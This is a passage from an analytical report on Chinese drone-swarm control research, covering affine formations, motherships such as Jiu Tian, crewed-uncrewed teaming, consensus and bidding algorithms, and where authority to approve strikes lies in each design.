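Wang and colleagues thought this was possibly the first coordinated flight of more than 20 fixed-wing drones under distributed algorithms, "at least in China". They wrote that most earlier studies had relied on preplanned paths. CETC had already flown 119 fixed-wing drones in 2017, so the claim has to rest on the control method rather than the number of drones.

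### Formations steered by several leaders

A follower with a fixed offset keeps the same position relative to its leader until someone changes the offset. Since the 2019 flights, NUDT researchers, including Wang Xiangke, have worked on affine formations, in which the leaders can stretch, shrink, rotate or slant the whole formation by moving relative to one another. This takes three leaders in two dimensions and four in three dimensions.

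Each follower's position is a fixed weighted average of the leaders' positions. Suppose leader 1 is 100 meters ahead of a reference point, and leaders 2 and 3 are level with the point, 50 meters to its left and right respectively. A follower with weights of 20 percent for leader 1, 60 percent for leader 2 and 20 percent for leader 3 flies 20 meters ahead of the point and 20 meters to its left.

The formation now has to pass through a narrow gap, so leaders 2 and 3 move inward until each is 20 meters from the center line. The same percentages still place the follower 20 meters ahead, but now only 8 meters to the left. The follower therefore moves inward with the leaders without receiving a new slot.

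Li, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Affine formation tracking control of unmanned aerial vehicles*, proved that their control law brings followers to their places in the formation even when the drones fly different trajectories. They added a version that keeps within the speed limits of fixed-wing aircraft and tested it in simulation.

A follower can steer by three neighbors, whose own positions depend on the leaders, instead of receiving the leaders' signals directly. However, a crash or a broken radio link can then leave it without a usable reference. *Distributed Framework Construction for Affine Formation Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to repair the network using only nearby drones. In one example, a follower that three others depend on drops out. One of the three takes over its position in the network, and the others switch to new neighbors.

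They also compared their method with a central optimization program by having both build networks of the same size on a laptop. For seven drones, the central program took almost 13 minutes, which is too long for a formation that has just lost a drone. The local method took less than two thousandths of a second, and it connected 200 drones in 1.3 seconds. The central program is slower partly because it looks for the best possible network, while the local method only needs one that works.

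NUDT's more recent design returns to the division of labor in the 2019 flights. In *Hierarchical control method for affine formation of fixed-wing UAV swarm*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide the swarm into a leader layer and a follower layer. The leaders fly preset paths and together create the reference shape, while the followers only track the positions it sets for them. Aircraft in both layers avoid obstacles and one another. The paper appeared online in September 2025 and in a 2026 issue of the Chinese aviation journal *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*.

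Ao and colleagues tested the method by running the control software with six simulated drones, which got into formation and flew without colliding. They also released their code. Their method is more flexible than the one from 2019, but the evidence that it works in the air is weaker, because Wang and colleagues tested theirs on 21 real aircraft, with real wind and radios.

Other Chinese researchers are working on the same kind of formation. *Predefined-time affine formation maneuvering control for fixed-wing UAV swarm* (2025) presents a method that lets the designer set in advance how long the followers may take to reach their places. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predefined-Time Affine Formation Fault-Tolerant Control for Fixed-Wing UAVs*, extend this to drones with faulty actuators, the parts that move the control surfaces or drive the engine. Both papers test their methods in simulation.

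Simpler leader-follower formations have flown elsewhere in China. Wu, Deng and colleagues tested one at Beihang University (*Experimentation on Leader-Following Formation for Fixed-Wing UAVs*). At Chengdu Aircraft, which makes the J-20 fighter, Zhao, Ti and colleagues flew three, four and five scaled-down drones in wedge and diamond formations (*Multi-UAV cooperative formation control and flight test verification*, 2024). Their tests covered a whole flight, from assembling the formation to breaking it up in an orderly way and landing each aircraft.

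### Leadership and targeting authority

In the 2019 flights, the leaders' paths determined where 15 other aircraft went. But the control law uses positions, headings and speeds to compute the follower's heading and speed, and has no term for a target, a weapon or permission to attack. A follower can leave the formation and attack a radar truck on a ground station's order, without any decision by the leader.

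The vocabulary can obscure this. In *A Multi-UAV Formation Obstacle Avoidance Method Combined Improved Simulated Annealing*, the "target point" is the leader's destination, and a follower's "virtual target" is its slot in the formation. A sentence about drones "tracking their targets" may therefore be about keeping formation. Ao and colleagues use the Chinese terms *zhangji* for the lead aircraft and *liaoji* for its wingmen, which come from crewed aviation, where the lead pilot usually does command the others.

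Zhao and colleagues use titles that sound even more military for the three levels of their network, which translate roughly as group leader, team leader and wingman. The functions they describe are forming up, keeping station, changing shape and separating safely. An analyst could easily take the titles for a chain of command in which the group leader distributes targets to the team leaders, but the titles alone don't show that a group leader handles targets at all.

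Researchers who deal with attacks tend to use a separate control law for them. In *Cooperative Formation and Attack Control for Multiple Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2025), from Northwestern Polytechnical University, simulated drones follow a virtual leader to keep formation, then switch to a guidance algorithm that makes them hit the target at the same time. This reduced the differences between their impact times by more than 95 percent compared with proportional navigation, a common homing method. The virtual leader is only a moving point, so the target must be chosen by whoever or whatever supplies it to the attack algorithm.

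Each drone in NUDT's 2019 swarm had a similar separation, with one software module to plan missions and negotiate tasks and another to steer the aircraft. A companion paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms*, added target recognition and tracking to the flights, neither of which depends on which drone leads the formation.

Leadership and targeting authority can still end up in the same aircraft, often because of what it carries. Suppose only the leader has the mission plan, including a list of three depots to attack. The followers have just their offsets from the leader. If the leader flies over the second depot and signals the followers to release their bombs, the target for the whole formation comes from the leader's plan. The offsets also determine roughly where each bomb falls. American bombers worked much like this in the Second World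 War, when many crews dropped their bombs as soon as they saw the lead aircraft drop its own.

A better sensor can have the same effect. If the leader has an infrared camera and the followers are cheap drones with only a satellite receiver and a warhead, the followers can attack only at coordinates sent by another node. The leader's recognition software then largely determines the target list, even if the followers divide up the targets and an officer approves each strike.

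The leader may also be the swarm's gateway drone, with the only radio link to the ground station. An officer's approval of a strike, or an order to call it off, must then pass through the leader, which relays the message but has no authority to approve anything itself.

An engineer would look at the messages a formation's leader sends to find out whether it also has targeting authority. Position, heading and speed are enough for the followers to keep their places. If the messages also contain target coordinates, a task number or a release command, the leader is passing on targeting decisions, which it may have made itself or received from an officer.

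The drones in the 2019 flights were identical, so no leader had a better camera or radio than its followers. The leaders had flight paths, which the followers didn't need. If those paths had led to a target and the followers had carried bombs to release on the leaders' signal, the paths would have determined what the swarm attacked. The commander in the ground vehicle, not the leaders, plotted those paths.

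## Motherships and crewed aircraft in command of drones

The leaders in NUDT's formations gave their followers positions to fly in. In hierarchical control, as with Scharre's squad of four drones, an upper node instead assigns a task, such as searching a valley or jamming a radar, and leaves at least some of the details to the drones below it. The upper node can be a ground station, a large drone that carries smaller ones (a mothership) or a crewed aircraft, and it doesn't have to fly in formation with the drones it commands.

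Layered control makes the planning problem smaller. A single planner that matches 96 drones to 96 targets needs a table of 9,216 flight times. If the drones form 12 squads of eight, the upper node can sort the targets into 12 clusters of eight and match squads to clusters with a 144-entry table. Each squad then uses its own 64-entry table, for a total of 912 entries.

The drawback is that this excludes pairings across squads. A truck may be just inside the southern squad's area, six minutes from that squad's nearest drone but one minute from a drone in the northern squad. The southern squad will still send its own drone unless the upper node redraws the boundary.

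*Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system* is a 2024 Chinese review by Zhang, Li and colleagues of crewed aircraft working with drones. They write that mixed schemes combine the strengths of central and distributed assignment but are hard to design and need capable drones and reliable data links. In their comparison, purely distributed assignment reacts quickly and tolerates failures but produces poorer plans, partly because today's drones have little computing power.

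### One order on its way down

Suppose a headquarters wants the air defenses around a river crossing out of action from 10:00 to 10:30. It sends this order to a crewed command aircraft with eight drones and forbids attacks within 300 meters of a hospital. The crew sends four drones to search the east bank and keeps the other four, which are armed, in reserve. One of the search drones acts as coordinator and divides the bank into four strips.

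Drone 3 finds a missile launcher and reports it to the coordinator, which forwards the report to the aircraft. The crew checks the map, sees that the launcher is 700 meters from the hospital, and makes it a target. The order reserves approval for headquarters, so the crew sends the image there and waits. When approval arrives, the crew passes it to the armed drones, which compare flight times and give the job to drone 6.

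| Layer | What it decides | What it only relays |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | The aim, the time window, the protected area and the approval of the strike | Nothing |
| Command aircraft | Which group does what, and whether the launcher becomes a target | The image going up and the approval coming down |
| Search coordinator | Which drone searches which strip | Drone 3's report |
| Armed drones | Which of them attacks | Nothing |

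The crew has a good deal of power here, but it can't approve a strike. Adding one sentence to the order would let the crew, instead of headquarters, approve attacks on missile launchers outside the protected area.

### Why a mothership might process the data

The Chinese concept of "mothership warfare", which Zhang Yuantao and colleagues described in 2019, puts a larger aircraft between small drones and their distant base. Because small drones have a short range, the mothership can simply carry them most of the way and release them near the target. There are also good reasons to have it process the drones' data.

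Weight is one reason to put a powerful computer on the mothership. The computer and its battery would take up much of what a small drone can lift, but their weight hardly matters on an aircraft of several tons. The mothership's computer can also serve the whole swarm and return after the mission, whereas an attack drone's computer is destroyed when the drone hits its target.

Another reason is radio capacity. The 96 drones in the earlier estimate produced about 97 megabits per second, almost all of it video. A mothership can collect the video over short links and send headquarters only the sightings. Twenty sightings a minute, each with a 50-kilobyte picture, need about 0.13 megabits per second, roughly one seven-hundredth as much.

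Height helps as well. At the frequencies most drones use, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curvature of the Earth limits their reach. A common approximation for the greatest distance between two antennas, in kilometers, is

d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the antennas' heights in meters. A ground station with a 10-meter mast can reach a drone flying at 300 meters from up to 84 kilometers away. For a mothership at 10,000 meters, the limit is about 483 kilometers. Hills, weak transmitters and jamming shorten both distances.

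As with recognition software on the small drones themselves, the mothership's software would then limit which targets an officer could select.

*Multi-target Tracking Based on the Collaboration of Mother-daughter Multi-UAV* (2025) describes a small working system built by Chinese researchers. A mother drone carries smaller drones, follows a group of moving targets, and sends one small drone to track each target. To keep as many targets as possible in view, the mother drone plans its path around the smallest circle that encloses them.

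Flying above the center of the smallest circle that contains all the targets works better than flying above their average position. If four trucks stand close together and a fifth is a kilometer away, the average position is 200 meters from the four and 800 meters from the fifth. The center of the circle is 500 meters from all of them, so a camera that can see 600 meters in every direction covers all five trucks from there but would miss the fifth from the average position.

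The mother drone then predicts where each target will go and dispatches the small drones accordingly. The researchers tested the method in simulation and outdoors with real drones. The mother drone makes the assignments, but the small drones only observe their targets, so nobody has to approve a strike.

### Jiu Tian

The best-known Chinese mothership is Jiu Tian, a jet drone from the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC). CNA relayed a report that it had flown in June 2025, but TWZ's *China’s High-Flying Swarm Mothership Drone Has Flown* (2025) says AVIC announced its maiden flight on December 11, in Pucheng County, Shaanxi Province. The drone has a wingspan of 25 meters and a maximum takeoff weight of 16 metric tons. AVIC says it can carry 6 tons and fly for 12 hours.

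CNA puts its load at 100 to 150 small attack drones. That allows at most 40 to 60 kilograms per drone, before subtracting the weight of the launching equipment, so the drones would have to be fairly small. Drones of this size gain the most from a larger aircraft's computer.

At the Zhuhai airshow in 2024, the English label on Jiu Tian's payload section read "Isomerism Hive Module". TWZ took this for a mistranslation, since isomerism is a term from chemistry. The Chinese word for isomerism, *yigou*, also means "heterogeneous" in computing, so the label probably referred to a hive for different types of drones. AVIC later confirmed that the module was for launching swarms.

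There is much less evidence that Jiu Tian has launched one. State television showed a rendering of a launch, and The Aviationist (2025) describes a concept video in which the drones leave through doors in the sides of the fuselage. Zhongtian Feilong, a smaller Chinese company, provided stronger evidence for its own mothership in April 2021, when it released a video of the aircraft dropping a small drone in flight. According to Janes, the company said the aircraft could launch an attack drone, a jamming drone and a reconnaissance drone together.

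Jiu Tian was still in testing in 2026. On April 15, the civil aviation authority for northwestern China inspected the flight test center in Weinan, the city that administers Pucheng, according to Army Recognition's *China Advances Jiutian Drone Mothership for Battlefield Logistics and Swarm Deployment*. AVIC also promotes the aircraft for cargo and disaster relief, which don't require a swarm.

Analysts disagree about the Jiu Tian's role. Grey Dynamics' *Jiu Tian* describes it as a command node meant to coordinate smaller drones in flight. In Gulf News' *China's sky monster*, the Chinese military analyst Song Zhongping calls it essentially a drone carrier for attacks that overwhelm defenses by numbers. No source shows it selecting targets or assigning them to other drones. The published evidence better supports the carrier description, but the only evidence that it can launch a swarm is AVIC's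 stated intent and animation.

The mothership's equipment doesn't show whether onboard software or a distant officer would choose targets for the small drones. TWZ points out a camera turret, a nose that could hold a radar, and a dome with room for an antenna for communication beyond the horizon. Software on board could find targets using the camera and radar, or an officer hundreds of kilometers away could choose them through the antenna link.

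### Five levels of control from a cockpit

A crewed aircraft can also fill this middle layer. Zhang and colleagues divide cooperation between crewed aircraft and drones into five levels. The crew's range of control and the drone's abilities both grow with each level.

| Level | The crew's connection to the drone | What the drone can do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data goes through a ground station | Follow a fixed control scheme |
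| 2 | The crew receives the drone's data directly | Diagnose faults and reconfigure itself |
| 3 | The crew controls the payload | Replan its task when the situation changes |
| 4 | The crew controls the flight | Coordinate with other drones and systems |
| 5 | The crew controls launch and recovery | Learn, and organize itself within a swarm |

The middle column closely matches the levels in STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for drone control that Zhang and colleagues cite. Taken together, the middle and right-hand columns show the crew gaining control while the drone needs less of it. These trends are compatible if the crew can take over more functions at the higher levels but rarely has to.

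None of the levels establishes who approves a strike. At level 3, for example, the payload could be a camera or a missile. A crew that points a drone's camera may have no authority over its weapons, and a crew able to fire a drone's missile may still need permission from the ground.

### Command by intervention

A pilot who steered several drones by hand would have little time left to fly their own aircraft. Chinese researchers therefore favor "command by intervention". The drones carry out their tasks by themselves, and the crew steps in only when something needs correcting, a role the Chinese military calls "on the loop".

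The idea dates back to at least 2015, when Chen Jun and co-authors published a paper on "limited intervention" that Zhang and colleagues cite. A 2016 paper by the same lead author bases the method on fuzzy cognitive maps, which are networks of considerations where the number on each link shows how strongly one affects another.

In a made-up example of such a map, a drone's software calculates a score for turning back. The threat from an enemy radar has a value of 0.8 and a weight of 0.6, the importance of the target has a value of 0.9 and a weight of −0.5, and the shortage of fuel has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 0.4. The score is 0.48 − 0.45 + 0.08 = 0.11. The drone turns back only if the score is above 0.3, so it carries on.

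The crew then learns that the target is probably a decoy and lowers its importance from 0.9 to 0.3. The score rises to 0.48 − 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.41, and the drone turns back. The crew changes only the importance value, and the software flies the drone. In a full map the considerations also affect one another, so the software repeats the calculation until the values settle.

How much work this saves depends on how often the drones need attention. If each of six drones needs 15 seconds of a crew member's time every two minutes, they take up 90 of every 120 seconds, which leaves little time for other duties. If each needs the same 15 seconds only every ten minutes, they take up 90 of every 600 seconds, which a crew member could fit around other duties.

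A crew's targeting authority depends on what a drone does when the crew doesn't respond. If a drone that has found a launcher holds its fire until the crew responds, the crew has the power to approve the attack. If it attacks after 20 seconds unless the crew objects, the crew can only call off an attack that somebody else approved earlier. "Command by intervention" can describe either design. Under the second, if the crew spent those 20 seconds dodging a missile, the attack would go ahead without their having looked at it.

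### Who finds and who fires

Crews and drones can divide the work of an attack in two main ways. A drone can find the target and a crewed aircraft can fire at it, which keeps the crew farther from the defenses during the search. Or the crew can find the target with the larger aircraft's better sensors, then send a drone forward to fire.

Chinese forces have practiced using drones to find targets for helicopters. Zhang and colleagues cite a PLA Daily article from April 2022 about a drone guiding a helicopter attack, and a Xinhua report from January 2023 on a joint strike drill with helicopters and drones. But their list of 19 major crewed-uncrewed teaming trials contains only American, British and Australian projects. In an American trial that began in 2013, Apache helicopter crews received a drone's video and controlled its route and payload, which corresponds to level 4.

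The decision to strike can be made by someone other than whoever fires the weapon. In a 2023 Chinese exercise with a GJ-2 armed reconnaissance drone and J-16 fighters, the target data went to a control tower, which ordered the fighters to strike.

The drone supplied information, the tower gave the order, and the fighter crews delivered the weapons. The tower therefore held the power to approve the strike, and it assigned the target by sending the fighters. This authority stayed on the ground even though the crews were closer to the target. The crews could presumably have broken off if they had seen something wrong, but pilots ordinarily have that discretion, and it would not have put them in command of the drone.

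An exchange through the ground is level 1 on Zhang and colleagues' scale. The exercise showed that a drone and fighters could take part in the same attack, but it did not show a J-16 crew commanding a drone, although the occupant of the J-16's second seat could in principle do so.

### Chinese programs in late 2026

China has aircraft that could fill these roles, but there is little evidence of how it would command them. The FH-97A is a jet drone designed as a loyal wingman, meaning it would fly with a crewed fighter and take tasks from the fighter's crew. Its maker is Feihong, a company under the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. It is unclear how close the FH-97A is to military service.

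Liang (2026) reports in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* that Feihong will show a new version of its Hongshan software at the Zhuhai airshow, which opens on December 7. The 2024 version demonstrated coordinated swarm flights. The new one connects drones, ground vehicles and boats, and takes account of the mission's goals, the surroundings and what each machine can do.

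A system like this could handle the middle layer of a hierarchy, turning a general goal into tasks for particular machines. It could run in a command vehicle, in an aircraft or partly on the drones, and its location would determine where control over task assignment lies.

Other drones are more developed as aircraft. According to TWZ, the PLA announced in November 2025 that the GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing attack drone, had entered operational service. CNA thought an unnamed, fighter-sized drone in the September 2025 parade might be a loyal wingman, but called its readiness for missions debatable.

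In early December 2026, state television showed two more stealth drones at the Zhuhai site, one of them previously unseen. *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026) reports that Chinese internet users guessed they were loyal wingmen, reconnaissance aircraft or stealthy training targets. Observers could not tell from the drones' shape whether they were loyal wingmen or targets, though a loyal wingman would need a far closer connection to a fighter's crew.

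### Keeping a person nearby

The main argument for a crewed command aircraft is that it keeps a person in command when long-distance links fail. An enemy may jam satellites or destroy a ground station hundreds of kilometers away, but a crew 50 kilometers from the drones can still radio them directly. With the same equipment, halving the distance roughly quadruples the strength of the received signal, so a jammer needs about four times the power to jam it.

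A crew that loses contact with headquarters can make only the decisions it is authorized to make. In the river-crossing example, the crew could redirect the search and call off an attack, but it couldn't approve one. Headquarters would have to delegate that power in advance for the crew to take its place. The tower in the 2023 exercise didn't need to delegate approval, because it gave the order itself.

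Chinese objections to the arrangement begin with the crew's workload. A fighter crew already has to fly, watch for threats and manage its own weapons, and drones are likely to need the most attention when the aircraft itself is in danger. In a 2018 paper that Zhang and colleagues cite, Zhong Yun and co-authors treated the decision to intervene as a problem of human factors, the study of what people can reliably do with a machine.

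The arrangement also depends on the data link between the aircraft and the drones. A shorter link is harder to jam, but the drones can still lose it when the aircraft turns, drops behind a hill or switches off its transmitter to hide. Passing a mission through several layers adds links that can fail. If the armed drones at the river crossing lost contact with the aircraft, an approval from headquarters would reach the cockpit but not the drones.

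Finally, the crew is exposed to enemy fire, and flying high to extend the command aircraft's radio range increases the danger. By the same formula, a ground radar with a 10-meter-high antenna can have a line of sight to an aircraft at 10,000 meters from about 425 kilometers away. The crew can fly lower or stay farther back, but either choice makes the drones harder to control. The aircraft's transmissions can also reveal its position.

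An uncrewed mothership would put no crew in this danger, but it would be about as exposed. Long-range missiles such as the American Patriot can reach above Jiu Tian's ceiling of 15 kilometers, although a social media post reproduced by The Aviationist claims that this ceiling puts it above almost all air defenses. With nobody on board, a person could command the drones only over the long-distance link that the nearby crew was supposed to replace.

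## Distributed control by consensus

Distributed control needs no mothership or crewed command aircraft, so an enemy has no single especially valuable aircraft to shoot down. Each drone runs the same calculation using data from the few drones in radio range, and the swarm acts on the result they converge on. The basic method for reaching this common result is consensus control.

### The averaging rule

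Wang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Agent Distributed Coordination Control*, a survey from NUDT, review many versions of the rule by which drones move a value toward their neighbors' values. A simple one is

new xᵢ = xᵢ + ε Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the drone's own value, xⱼ is a neighbor's value, the sum covers all of its neighbors, and ε is a fraction that the designers choose.

Suppose four drones fly in a line, and each can exchange data only with the drones next to it. Their headings are 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, and ε is one quarter. Drone 1 has one neighbor, whose heading is 10 degrees higher, so its own heading increases by 2.5 degrees. Drone 2 has one neighbor 10 lower and another 10 higher, so the differences cancel out and its heading stays at 20 degrees in the first round.

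| Round | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 20 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 20.6 | 29.4 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 28.0 |
| Final value | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Whatever one drone gains from a neighbor, that neighbor loses, so the four values always add up to 100 and can only agree at their average, 25. After 17 rounds, every drone is within one degree of 25, even though drone 1 has never received a message from drones 3 or 4.

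Suppose drone 1 keeps transmitting 10 and ignores what it receives. After ten rounds the other three are at about 17, 23 and 27, and they keep falling. They can stop changing only when every drone matches its neighbors, and because drone 1 stays at 10, all four must then be at 10. It takes 66 rounds for every drone to get within one degree of 10.

Drones 2, 3 and 4 run the same software in both cases. An engineer who examined only those three would find a distributed calculation with no commander, even though drone 1 alone determines the result in the second case. Wang and colleagues also point out in their survey that consensus with a leader and consensus without one have the same foundations, because the network and the rule can make an ordinary member act as a leader.

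Drone 1 might hold its value because an officer on the ground set it to 10. The officer would then command all four drones through a radio link to just one of them. But a broken receiver could also make drone 1 hold its value, and the other three would then follow a drone that nobody had chosen as leader.

### Headings, positions and a shared picture

Heading is the classic example of a value that drones agree on by consensus. According to the survey, research on consensus began with a model by the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues, in which particles all move at the same speed but in different directions. Software for real drones has to average headings as vectors, because the plain average of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, which would turn two drones that are flying almost due north toward the south.

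Drones can also use consensus to keep formation without a leader. Each drone subtracts its assigned offset from its position and shares the result as its estimate of where the formation's center should be. A drone that belongs 30 meters east of the center and is now 530 meters east of a reference point shares the value 500. Once all the drones agree on the center, each is in its place.

A more ambitious use is situation consensus, in which the drones agree on what is on the ground. Suppose three drones photograph the same vehicle, and their software puts the chance that it is a radar truck at 90 percent on drone 1, 40 percent on drone 2 and 50 percent on drone 3. The average is 60 percent. If the swarm's threshold for adding a vehicle to its target list is 80 percent, this one stays off the list, though drone 1 alone would have added it.

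In that example, no single drone selects or rejects the target. The result depends on all three cameras and on the person who set the threshold at 80 percent. An investigator might therefore be unable to attribute the selection to any one drone.

Plain averaging is too crude for most real uses, because one drone may have a clear view while another is looking through smoke. The software can give the clearer view more weight, but it also has to avoid counting a sighting twice. If drone 2 passes on drone 1's sighting and drone 3 treats it as new, the software counts one photograph twice. The drones also need to label targets the same way. If "target 4" is a truck in one drone's memory and a bus in another's, the drones may agree on which of them should attack target 4 and still hit the bus.

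*Development status and key technologies of cooperative control of bird-inspired UAV swarms* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites papers from 2020 and 2023 on "situation awareness consensus" in drone swarms. This topic is newer than consensus on headings, for which researchers had largely worked out the mathematics by the mid-2000s.

### Bidding for targets

Drones can't agree on a target assignment by averaging, because there is no midpoint between "drone 3 attacks" and "drone 4 attacks". They usually bid instead, as in Scharre's example of the truck. *An Overview of Recent Progress in the Study of Distributed Multi-agent Coordination* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2012) therefore treats task assignment and consensus as separate branches of the field. Many bidding methods still use a form of consensus so that every drone records the same winner.

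Suppose a drone scores each target by subtracting the flight time in minutes from the target's value. A radar truck worth 10 that is six minutes away scores 4, and a supply truck worth 5 that is two minutes away scores 3. The drone therefore bids 4 for the radar truck, which goes to the highest bidder.

The drone bids for the radar truck because of these scores, so whoever sets the values influences the result, just as whoever sets the weights in a central planner's table does. If a staff officer had valued the radar truck at 8 instead of 10, the drone would have scored it at 2 and bid for the supply truck.

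The Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm, a standard method of this kind, lets each drone bid for a series of tasks. *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses it as a baseline in a simulated disaster in which drones deliver medicine and food. The paper also limits the bids. A drone carrying food can't bid to deliver medicine, and each drone can take on only a limited number of tasks and must be able to reach each one before a deadline.

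An attack swarm could use similar constraints to match warheads to targets, set a time window or exclude an area. Constraints are stricter than penalties, which a high enough value can outweigh. If planners subtract 3 from the value of any vehicle near a hospital, a radar truck worth 10 still counts as 7 there and beats a supply truck worth 5 at the same distance. If they exclude the area, no drone can bid for the radar truck, however valuable it is.

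People can therefore exercise authority before launch by setting the values, the threshold for adding a target and the excluded areas. Software developers may set some of these and a commander others. The settings work less well when the drones' data is inaccurate. If jamming shifts a drone's estimate of its position by 400 meters, the drone may bid for a target inside an excluded area.

### NUDT's five-layer architecture

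Liu Zhihong and colleagues at NUDT built a complete five-layer system in which drones negotiate with each other. They flew it in 2019 or earlier with up to 21 aircraft.

| Layer | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level control | A small real-time computer on each drone | Controls speed, height and attitude |
| High-level control | A more powerful computer on each drone | Processes images, plans tasks and guides the drone |
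| Coordination | The same powerful computer | Forms groups and divides tasks among the drones |
| Communication | Radios on the drones and the ground | Carries commands, positions and images |
| Human interaction | The ground station | Displays information and sends the operators' commands |

The high-level layer follows the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a decision-making model from US Air Force officer John Boyd. The software finds an object in the camera image and works out where it is (observe and orient), plans a route (decide) and steers the drone along it (act). Each drone runs its own loop. Liu and colleagues criticize an earlier system, Telekyb, for planning missions on the ground, which limited how many drones it could handle.

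When a mission arrives, the coordination layer forms a group based on the mission's needs and which drones can communicate. It splits the mission into tasks, assigns them to the drones and reassigns them if it finds a conflict. In a tracking mission, the drones negotiate which targets each will follow. In formation flight, they negotiate which drones will lead, so a leader-follower formation can begin with a distributed decision.

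Liu and colleagues call the architecture "fully distributed", which is accurate for coordination among the drones, but operators on the ground still choose the missions. They select commands such as searching for targets, tracking them or getting into formation, and can string several together. The ground station sends the next command once it receives an acknowledgment of the previous one. Each drone also has a separate remote-control link so that a pilot can take over if something goes wrong.

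One of the experiments tested target recognition and tracking with three drones. In this design, the drones search for a moving target in an area specified by the mission. In the experiment, onboard software detected the target, and the drones combined their estimates of its position. They then circled it at a radius of 100 meters, spaced 120 degrees apart. When a building hid the target from one drone, the others could still see it.

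Detection alone switches a drone from searching to circling, and the paper describes no step in which a person confirms the target. Operators can watch images and video sent to the ground, and the designers wanted the display to highlight important findings, but the drones do not have to wait for a response. Operators set the mission and the search area, and the recognition software picks out the object within that area.

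The paper doesn't describe a weapon, so a false detection would only have made the drones circle the wrong object. If NUDT armed the system, it could include or omit a confirmation step between detection and attack without changing how the drones negotiate.

The experiment is weaker evidence on target assignment. It showed that three drones could find and follow a target together without a central controller, but not that they could divide several targets among themselves, because there was only one. Liu and colleagues name auctions and optimization as methods the coordination layer could use, but they do not report which one, if any, ran during the flights.

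### Dong Xiwang's architecture and later tests

In the NUDT design, each drone has its own decision loop, and a separate layer handles negotiation. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture and key technologies of intelligent cooperative IOODA technology system*, make every stage of the loop cooperative and add "interaction" at the beginning, the extra I in IOODA. Their five technologies are self-organizing interaction, cooperative perception, cooperative cognition, cooperative decision-making and planning, and cooperative guidance and control. Each drone exchanges information with only a limited number of nearby drones.

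For a group of drones hunting a radar truck, this would mean setting up a network, combining their sightings, judging what the truck is and how much of a threat it poses, dividing up the work and coordinating their arrival. Dong and colleagues cite studies of threat assessment and of recognizing an opponent's intentions. Ranking vehicles by threat is a large part of selecting targets, because the top of the ranking can easily serve as a target list.

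None of the five technologies corresponds to Liu and colleagues' human interaction layer, but the list doesn't rule out a person taking part in the decision stage, for example by approving the plan.

Dong and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Yu, Dong and others on using consensus to make missiles hit a moving target at the same time. If three missiles would arrive in 40, 46 and 52 seconds, the two nearer ones can fly longer, curved paths until all three estimated arrival times match. The target is set outside the consensus process, as in Northwestern Polytechnical University's simulated attacks.

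Dong is well placed to influence other designers. His university page lists him as head of Beihang's unmanned systems institute and deputy secretary-general of CICC, the society that issued the 2025 standards.

Since 2019, Chinese researchers have produced better evidence of distributed flying than of distributed target assignment. In *Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild*, a 2022 paper in *Science Robotics*, a Zhejiang University team flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest. Each drone planned its own path on board and broadcast it to the others, so that they could avoid the bamboo and one another. The work is cited in a paper whose lead author, He, works at the PLA's Army Engineering University.

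The clearest flight test of task assignment in the same review is American. In January 2022, one real MQ-20 drone and five simulated ones searched an area together. When a simulated enemy entered it, the formation itself selected which aircraft would break away to fight. CETC's Atlas demonstration showed no comparable division of work.

### Slow agreement over sparse links

How quickly drones agree depends on how many of them can communicate directly. If all four drones in the heading example could exchange data, the same rule would bring them to 25 degrees in a single round, because each would add to its own heading a quarter of its differences from the other three. In the line, they took 17 rounds to get within one degree. Doubling the length of the line roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed to shrink the differences by the same proportion.

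At five rounds a second, 17 rounds take 3.4 seconds, which is fast enough for choosing a heading. The 66 rounds that the drones needed to follow drone 1 take about 13 seconds, during which a drone flying at 18 meters per second covers nearly 240 meters.

Adding links uses up radio capacity. Liu and colleagues used long-range radios for commands and coordination, and they put the bandwidth of such radios at roughly 100 kilobits per second. If 21 drones each sent a 100-byte status message ten times a second, they would need 168 kilobits per second. They would have to send shorter messages, send them less often or exchange data with fewer neighbors, and the last two options slow down agreement.

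Late messages can also prevent agreement. A drone that compares its own old value with equally old values from its neighbors keeps correcting differences that have already shrunk, and it may overshoot further each time. For a fixed network in which every message is equally late, Wang and colleagues' survey gives the condition for agreement as

delay < π / (2λ)

where λ is a number that depends on the pattern of links and on how strongly the drones react to one another. If each neighbor pulls a drone's value by one degree per second for every degree of difference, the limit is 0.46 seconds for the line of four. With all four drones linked to one another it falls to 0.39 seconds, so the network that agrees fastest is slightly less tolerant of delay. The designers can avoid this limit by having each drone compare its neighbors' old values with its own current one. Agreement then survives any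 constant delay.

A break in the network is worse because it can split the swarm. If the link between drones 2 and 3 fails at the start, the first two drones settle at 15 degrees and the last two at 35. The values within each pair match exactly, so neither pair can detect the split from its own values. According to the survey, all four drones can still agree if the network reconnects often enough for information to get through.

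A split in the communication network disrupts bidding more than averaging. Two groups that can't communicate may both send a drone to the same target, or each may leave a target to the other. When they reconnect, a higher bid from one group can take a target away from a drone that has almost reached it. *Intelligent Unmanned Aerial Vehicles for Low-altitude Economy*, a Chinese review, lists the need for closely synchronized information as a weakness of auctions in general.

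Liu and Zhang designed their method for drones that can communicate over only 250 meters and spend much of the mission in separate groups. It discourages drones from bidding for distant tasks and locks a task once a drone is on its final approach. In simulation, the drones completed about 80 percent of their tasks, roughly seven percentage points more than with standard bidding rules under the same conditions. The method also required more messages and caused some wasted flying.

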